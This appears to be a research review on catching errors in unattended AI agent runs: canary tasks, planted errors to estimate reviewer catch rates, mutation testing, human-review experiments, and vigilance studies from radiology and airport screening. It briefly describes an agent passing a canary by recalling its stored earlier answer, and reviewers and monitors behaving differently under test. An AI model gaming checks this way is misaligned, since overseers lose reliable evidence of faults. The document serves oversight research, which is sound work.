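Suppose a fault spoils a share s of the agent's outputs at random. One canary comes out right despite the fault with probability 1 − s, and n canaries all come out right with probability (1 − s)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer, that probability can be at most 0.05, so

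n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

For a fault that spoils 5% of outputs, this gives 58.4, so it takes 59 canaries. A handy approximation for small shares is 3/s.

| Share of outputs spoiled | Canaries for a 95% chance | Nights, at five canaries a night |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 14 | 3 |
| 10% | 29 | 6 |
| 5% | 59 | 12 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 |

On average, a fault that affects 5% of tasks first shows up at the 20th canary, which is on the fourth night if five run each night. Running all 59 canaries in one evening would be faster, and the only expense would be the computing.

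In August 2025, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that it affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and InfoQ (2025) reports 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. If every affected answer had been wrong, a 95% chance of catching the bug would have taken 373 canaries at the start and 18 in the worst hour. Many affected answers were probably fine, so the true numbers would be higher. In response, Anthropic planned to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

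The formula also assumes that a healthy agent never gets a canary wrong. If it fails one in ten, a single wrong answer doesn't prove there is a fault, and only a higher failure rate would indicate one. The same 5% fault would raise the rate from 10% to 14.5%. Detecting that rise 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 570 canaries. Easier canaries avoid this problem, but the agent may still get them right when a fault ruins its harder work.

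Daily testing is affordable, at least for simple tasks. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100 known-answer tests, run every day on models from seven companies for less than $50 a time. In a trial run from 20 to 28 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes to the model. But scores varied enough from day to day to change the ranking of the models, so a low score on one day is only weak evidence that a model has got worse.

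Another kind of probe needs no correct answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requested a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probabilities the model gave the possible tokens. Hourly requests to 189 online model services over more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes. The method is cheap and sensitive, but it doesn't show whether a change made the answers worse.

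### Persistent faults and single mistakes

Canaries work best when a fault affects the planted task and the real work in the same way, as broken tools often do. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases through the interfaces that agents use. Eleven silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. Most of these ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. A query with a known answer would expose this if it used the same wrong filter name as the agent.

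When nobody knows the answer, the harness can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If a catalogue holds 120 blood samples, the counts of human and non-human samples must add up to 120. If the database ignores the species filter, it returns 120 for both counts and the sum is 240.

A failed canary should probably stop any work that depends on the faulty tool, because a warning alone may not be enough. In tests with seven open models, agents without protection gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. Adding a warning to the suspect result reduced this only to 70.1%, but when the harness withheld the result, it fell to 1.7%. The agents then mostly answered that they could not determine the count, which leaves the question open until morning but keeps a false number out of the work.

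Canaries are little help in detecting a single wrong decision in one task. The agent that compiled the sales report could have answered planted questions about another shop correctly all night and still made its tax mistake. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a lasting drop in an agent's ability from the occasional wrong answer that a healthy agent also gives. Its system uses reviews by other agents instead of known answers, and collects scores over many tasks before excluding an agent. For the same reason, it measures the detection delay as a number of tasks.

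A single mistake can become a persistent fault if the agent stores it. If an agent wrongly wrote "prices exclude tax" in its memory file, a planted question about the tax on a familiar product would reveal the error, but only if someone had thought of the question beforehand and the canary used the same memory.

A canary in a fresh session can miss faults that build up during a long one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug introduced on 26 March 2026. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug, and canaries in new sessions would presumably have missed it too. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more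 briefly, which had passed weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, which would take at least 99 canaries to detect.

### Estimating how many errors a reviewer missed

Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a batch of agent outputs. The reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 9 real errors. The catch rate for planted errors is 12/20, or 0.6. If it is the same for real errors, then

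estimated real errors = 9 / 0.6 = 15

so six real errors are still in the batch. The planted errors that the reviewer missed are in there too, so the harness needs a separate list of them in order to remove them afterwards.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 39% to 78%, which would mean about 12 to 23 real errors. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similarly wide 95% interval, from 55% to 95%, for an AI auditor that found 10 of 12 planted defects.

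A bigger sample doesn't help if planted and real errors are not equally hard to find. If the reviewer catches 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 9 real errors found imply a total of 30, so 21 remain rather than 6. Planted errors may well be easier to find, since they are limited to errors someone thought of. If they are harder to find, the estimate is too high.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption with 17 programs that different people had written for the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. The planted errors and the programs' original errors both varied widely in difficulty. Planted errors can therefore be hard to find, but a given set won't necessarily match the real ones in difficulty.

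Errors that somebody else has already found can replace planted ones. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, people outside the company found 4 of the 20 bugs that insiders already knew about, or 20%. They reported 20 bugs in all, so the estimated total is 100. These errors are real, but the ones insiders have already found are probably easier to find than average, so the total may still be too low.

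### Projected threats at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats on a large scale. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images. Earlier studies reported 80% to 90%. At many airports, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

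The 88% is probably higher than the rate for real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, after a correction for how the sample was chosen. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test, so the rate is still useful for comparing people. A catch rate from planted errors in agent work is probably best used in the same way, to compare reviewers or routines. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may help reviewers because people miss rare errors more often.

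### Gold-standard questions

Companies that pay people online for small tasks, such as labelling images, mix in gold-standard questions with known answers and discard the work of anyone who fails too many. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommended share of 10% to 20%. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb of using the square root of the number of answers, or 10 questions for 100 answers and about 32 for 1,000. If the pool of questions is small, workers start to recognise them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that workers can also share the answers with each other.

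Badly designed gold questions can make results less accurate than using none. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) found that some workers had apparently worked out the expected answers from details of the video files. A new set without this clue screened out 38.8% of submissions, and the remaining participants passed a second, hidden set 97.5% of the time. Lightly compressed videos scored −1.6 without gold questions and −1.9 with the old set, which suggested a clear loss of quality. With the new set they scored −0.1, almost indistinguishable from the originals.

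An agent could pass a canary without solving it. For example, if it keeps memory files and gets the same canary every night, it may look up its earlier answer. New questions of the same type would avoid this.

### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing applies the idea to automatic tests. A program makes a small change to the code, such as deleting a statement or swapping a plus for a minus, and runs the tests. If they still pass, they would presumably miss a similar real mistake. Google shows these undetected changes, called surviving mutants, to the code's author and reviewers during code review. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google shows at most seven times as many mutants as there are files, because too many might lead developers to stop using the system.

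*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed 14.7 million mutants from 662,584 code changes. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. The study was not randomised, but the researchers checked and rejected several other explanations, such as larger code changes.

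They also examined 1,502 important bugs that developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. This is some of the best evidence that planted errors can resemble real ones. The 70% figure is somewhat generous, though, because the researchers generated every possible mutant for each line, whereas the system in daily use generates only one.

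The researchers inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs. For 23 of them, no obvious small change to the code would have imitated the bug, for example because it lay in a configuration or a specification. Mutation testing can show whether tests would catch a badly implemented method, but not whether the method was the right one, so it would have been little help with the tax mistake in the sales report. It is very good at exposing tests that do nothing, such as the 67 checks in one deployed system that had silently tested nothing.

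### Tests in agent pipelines

Few comparable tests exist for AI agents, and nobody appears to have planted canaries throughout overnight runs and measured how many hours passed before a fault was detected. Few organisations even have reliable ways to assess the quality of AI output in everyday use, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss. They know of no published test like this for the people who review what the companies' monitors flag. American clinical laboratories, by contrast, already have to test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

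Pistillo and colleagues expect canary tests to overstate everyday detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides some support for this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial statements with planted errors, and it checked more when told that errors were more common. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line, and all of them with nine lookups.

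The tests that do exist mostly measure AI reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) put 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes through its checks, which stopped 64 of the defects. Several models then took turns as the reviewing agent. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, but they also wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean work. A catch rate therefore means little without clean samples, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a perfect one. (Most of the objections to clean changes did name real weaknesses, so "wrongly" is a little harsh.)

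Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A batch that contains only wrong numbers would overstate the ability of a reviewer who also has to notice missing information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

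In large tests, a model usually decides whether a reviewer's comment matches a planted error, and that model can be wrong too. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested its judging models with 3,384 planted findings and 2,256 sham defects. They recognised 3,362 of the planted findings and accepted 26 of the shams. If s is the share of true matches that a judge recognises and f is the share of shams it accepts, an observed catch rate p can be corrected to

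(p − f) / (s − f)

The correction hardly matters with a judge this good. For a judge that recognises 80% of true matches and accepts 10% of shams, the correction raises an observed rate of 45% to 50%.

Planted material can also disturb the real work. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) added decoy tools to agents' tasks. Agents that fell for the decoys succeeded somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.34), so the decoys did indicate a weakness. But adding them also lowered the success rates of the OpenAI, Google and small models tested, though not clearly those of the two Anthropic models. Running canaries in a separate copy of the session would avoid this interference. If the copy includes the agent's current context and memory, the canaries can still reveal faults that have built up during the night.

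## Experiments with people reviewing agent work

Most deployed agents depend on people to find their errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In the nightly example, the share of errors the reviewer caught mattered far more than when the review took place. Three research teams measured that share in 2026 by giving people work with known errors, and their results ranged from 39% to 54%.

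### Silent defects in short programs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

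They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 29% and 51%.

In one task, the program had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

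Few people skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced what each participant did, and the 43 failures break down like this:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

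More than half of the failures came from checks that had little chance of exposing the defect. One participant had mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. A morning reviewer would probably do better to start from the requirements and ask how each could have gone wrong than to run more checks of the same kind. The four people in the last row did notice the error, so the catch rate for measuring detection latency was 45%.

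Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the difference is presumably repair time, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed the defect. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

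The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began. If the six defects were equally common in the nightly example and each kept its own catch rate at every review, the expected latency would be about 84 hours, compared with 46 hours at a uniform 39%. Much of that increase comes from the class-merging error, whose catch rate is a very rough estimate based on one success in 12.

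### Feedback and visible failures

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in their first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. In between, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Afterwards they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. One said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain part of the gain. Still, people who review overnight runs rarely learn what they missed unless the error surfaces later. Planting a few errors and showing reviewers the ones they overlooked would give them similar feedback.

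Participants also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, a single success is enough to make a reviewer relax, which would be a problem for anyone reviewing mostly correct output.

But the samples are very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Even if we treat each task as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from 29% to 71% for the first group and from 0.2% to 41% for the second. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups' counts of 12 and 1 add up to only 13.

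Task difficulty may also have distorted the comparison, because different tasks appeared in different positions and their catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average catch rate (p = 0.02), but each average is based on about 12 people, some of whom were in the groups being compared.

The drop to 9% after a correct task is also odd, because participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

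### Finding errors in an agent's log

Someone who returns to a finished run has to judge it from the answer and the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

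In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed aquarium answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several examined it only if something in the answer looked unlikely, so a plausible estimate of a ticket price could go unchecked.

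The second experiment tested three ways of summarising the log. Participants imagined that they had set a task earlier and were now returning to the finished result. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking isn't reliable.

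Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible plan but can hide a step the agent carried out badly.

For the third experiment, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the log and linked each item to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one.

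With the new display, the average time to recognise a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, though chance could explain a difference of this size in such a small group. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

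### Confidence and correctness

People who miss an error are usually about as sure of themselves as people who find one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants failed to fix 43 silent defects and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of them (79%). Seeing their earlier results did not make participants' confidence more accurate.

A clearer display can make reviewers more confident in the wrong answers they accept. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third experiment, average confidence in those answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display. This was higher than participants' average confidence when they caught an error using that display, which was 4.2. Green check marks may have contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

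Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 programmers. Each participant read ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result). Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Because they also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, they probably rejected some of the wrong ones by luck. Unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experienced programmers did no better than beginners.

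Participants also accepted wrong assertions quickly, in an average of 97 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for correctly rejecting them. A written explanation beside the assertion didn't improve accuracy. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants did worse than with a complete explanation, but felt more confident than with no explanation. An agent's morning summary is also an incomplete explanation, so it may well have the same effect.

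Reviewers' accounts of how carefully they checked can be more useful than their confidence in the result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the silent defect and 3.5 when they missed it. The rating was informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, since some people give higher scores than others. So it is probably better to ask a reviewer "Did you check this as carefully as usual?" than "Are you sure it's right?"

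The table puts the measured rates side by side, together with how often people misjudged correct work.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Errors caught | Correct work misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short Python programs | 28 of 71 (39%) | – |
| Kaufman and Murali | Assertions about short functions | 49% | 26% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second experiment | Web research with a summary of the log | 36 of 69 (52%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
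| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third experiment | Web research with the full log | 26 of 48 (54%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |

In the nightly example, catch rates from 39% to 54% give an expected latency of about 46 down to 30 hours.

### Analyses, medical notes and long sessions

In data analysis, reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three people with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed each of 40 analyses written by agents. Their agreement on which ones had major errors was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human labels for agent logs can also be unreliable. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a second review of 30 logs that annotators had marked as successful found 8 failures, although it used different guidelines.

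Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that having people check notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians presumably remembered what they had said, so they could check the text against their memory. Omissions were harder to spot than wrong words. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors in notes that an AI system drafts from a recorded consultation.

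A series of good results may make reviewers more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from them. People reviewing an agent that has done well for weeks would have had far longer to start trusting it.

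There is little evidence on how log length affects human reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varied the level of detail, but its reviewers were language models. They were always shown the evidence against the work, and they caught over 99% of planted errors at every level of detail. Some models raised more false alarms as the detail increased. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

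The number of items probably matters too. Kaufman and Murali limited their sessions to ten items because participants in a small pilot began to lose attention after that. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that people became less accurate at distinguishing AI-written from human-written news after about 30 items. This is weak evidence because their judgments were no better than chance overall. The published figures also conflict, because 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made more than the 2,318 judgments reported.

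### From the experiment to the next morning

None of these experiments tested review after an overnight run. Participants in the Python study examined the code almost as soon as the agent had written it, only minutes after reading the requirements and instructing the agent themselves. By morning, a person has probably forgotten some of what they asked for, which would lower the catch rate. One participant in the first Magentic-UI experiment said that output was hard to go back to if they didn't check it immediately. But a night's sleep may also help someone see the work afresh. None of the experiments varied the delay, so they can't show which effect is larger.

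Participants also had to examine only one function or one answer, usually for a few minutes, whereas an overnight run may produce hundreds of changed lines or a long report. Reviewers are probably less likely to find any particular error in that much output. But a long run can also leave more signs of the same mistake, as when the yearly total in the sales report disagreed with the ledger.

Participants in the Python study gave the agent its task, which probably helped them catch errors because they knew what it was supposed to do. A colleague who reviews someone else's run lacks this advantage. However, the researchers wrote the requirements, and a shop owner knows their own prices far better than a participant knows an invented billing system. Owners who review their own agent's work might therefore catch a larger share of errors than the participants did.

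Errors were unusually common in the experiments. Four of the six Python tasks and half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI experiment were wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the catch rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more thoroughly. A 40% catch rate seems more likely to be too high than too low for a hurried review of an unfamiliar run, but it may be too low for an owner who checks important work against their own records.

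In everyday work, people may not review agent output at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely than others to receive a formal review from another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for these pull requests and to 46% for the rest. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline, but reviewers may also be paying less attention.

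Lighter review doesn't necessarily let more bugs through. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than within a week of other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to follow it with a new feature, so they seem to have been doing more work in general, not just fixing more mistakes. The study could link fixes to earlier pull requests only loosely, and it would have missed any silent error that nobody found within the two weeks it covered.

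## Trials of batch inspection in medicine, security and software

Someone who returns to an overnight run may have dozens of outputs to check in one sitting, which is called batch review. Nobody appears to have measured how the catch rate for agent work changes during such a sitting. In other jobs, the change depends on the task. People who watch a screen for brief signals miss more of them after half an hour, whereas radiologists can read breast X-rays for two hours with little or no decline. The rarity of errors seems to matter more than the length of the sitting.

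### Reading order in breast screening

In England, two specialists examine every screening mammogram, a set of four X-ray images of one woman's breasts. Each specialist works through the mammograms in batches of about 35. If specialists tire, two who follow the same order will both be at their worst for the last mammograms in the batch. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having one specialist start at the front of the batch and the other at the back, so that at least one should be fairly fresh for every mammogram.

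The trial ran for about a year at 46 screening centres. Software randomly chose the order for each of 37,688 batches, which covered 1,194,147 women and involved 360 readers.

| Outcome | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Screening found cancer | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Recalled for further tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| The two readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.04 points, so the trial was large enough to show that a benefit of 0.05 points is unlikely. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the other 16. However, readers departed from the planned order for 13% of the women in the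 opposite-order group.

The trial compared two reading orders within a batch, so it can't show whether batches are better or worse than single readings. The records of individual readers are more informative on fatigue. A first reader was about as likely to find a cancer at the 40th case as at the first, but the share of women that the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so there were fewer false alarms. However, 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to show.

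### Two hours without a break

Many readers go through several batches in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to study these longer sessions in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They treated consecutive batches as one session unless the reader had paused for at least 20 minutes. Besides the 8,761 cancers found by screening, they counted 2,046 that came to light through symptoms within three years of the screening and that both readers may have missed.

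As readers worked through 200 women's cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The chance of finding a cancer did not change significantly, even though most readers take more than two hours to read 200 cases. The researchers conclude that screening programmes should let experts work in long, uninterrupted sessions if they wish.

Their figures are still consistent with a small decline, however. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over a long session of 200 women, or 40 such steps, the best estimate is therefore an 8% fall in the odds (0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92), and the interval runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

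*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a decline of about this size in 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. The table shows the paper's estimates, adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

| Position in the batch | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
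| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% |
| 100th | 3.8 | 86.9% | 4.6% |
| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.9% |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.3% |

The English and Norwegian results may well show the same small effect, although the English researchers describe the two as partly at odds. In the nightly example, a fall in the catch rate from 88.6% to 84.8% would add little more than an hour to the expected latency. The absolute Norwegian catch rates are overestimates, because a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist had found it.

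The decline looks much steeper in the unadjusted Norwegian data. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch and only 3.8 after the 66th, probably because colleagues had sometimes warned them about suspicious images, which they then opened first. Backmann and colleagues left out the first three cases for this reason. Records of agent reviews could be misleading in the same way. If people open the most doubtful outputs first, they will find fewer errors later in the sitting even if they stay alert.

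### Batches compared with interrupted reading

Radiologists may read mammograms in batches or one at a time between other duties. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compared the two routines retrospectively, using 59,328 ordinary digital mammograms. Radiologists recalled 9.98% of the women when they read in batches and 11.3% when they read with interruptions. They found 4.27 cancers per 1,000 examinations in batches and 4.44 with interruptions, a difference that chance could explain. The same pattern appeared in 31,455 examinations with tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image.

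The women were not randomly assigned to the two routines, so differences between the patients or radiologists could explain part of the gap. But when a Boston hospital switched from immediate to batch reading during the COVID-19 pandemic, the recall rate again fell and the cancer detection rate stayed similar, according to AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates*.

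In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists read 150 mammograms both in uninterrupted batches and with interruptions. They judged 73.6% correctly in uninterrupted batches and 69.5% with interruptions, and felt busier and more tired when interrupted. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and 25 of the 150 women had cancer, a far higher proportion than in real screening.

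On this evidence, reviewing the whole batch in one quiet hour is probably at least as good as checking agent outputs one by one between meetings, and it should produce fewer false alarms.

### Where vigilance does decline

The idea that inspectors soon lose vigilance goes back to the Second World War. British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

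Hundreds of studies followed, but nearly all took place in laboratories. In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted only four earlier studies of vigilance in real work. The wartime radar report found a clear decline and the Norwegian study a small one. A later study of 16 radar operators and a study of airport baggage screeners found no decline.

An observer in the clock test can miss the hand's jump by losing attention for a second, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. Radiologists can also choose when to take a break, and they know that a real patient is waiting for the result. Agent output remains available for review, as a mammogram does, but watching a live agent's commands scroll past is closer to the clock test.

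European rules allow airport screeners to examine X-ray images for at most 20 minutes before a 10-minute break or a change of task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions over four months at an airport. One group kept to 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they wanted. According to a summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the two groups found the same share of projected threat images. Performance declined over time only when bags arrived at a high rate. CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, concludes that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration fades.

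The pace of review therefore seems to matter more than how long the session lasts. A reviewer who has to approve 60 outputs in the half hour before a meeting is in the same position as a screener with too many bags, even though the session is short.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

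Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with 20 young adults who looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. The table shows the results for the ten who could not correct their answers. The last two columns apply the same miss rates to an imaginary agent that produces 1,000 outputs.

| Share with a target | Share of targets missed | Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Faulty outputs missed |
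|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 100 | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 20 | 6 |

As the agent improves, the number of errors falls by a factor of 25, but the number the reviewer misses falls only by a factor of 8. The errors that remain also last longer. With these miss rates, the expected latency in the nightly example rises from about 12 to 20 hours.

The other ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the targets. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. The volunteers took less than three seconds per picture, so this explanation fits someone who clicks "approve" on a long series of small requests better than someone who reads a report. A short delay before each approval takes effect would be a simple safeguard for reviewers who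 approve requests this way.

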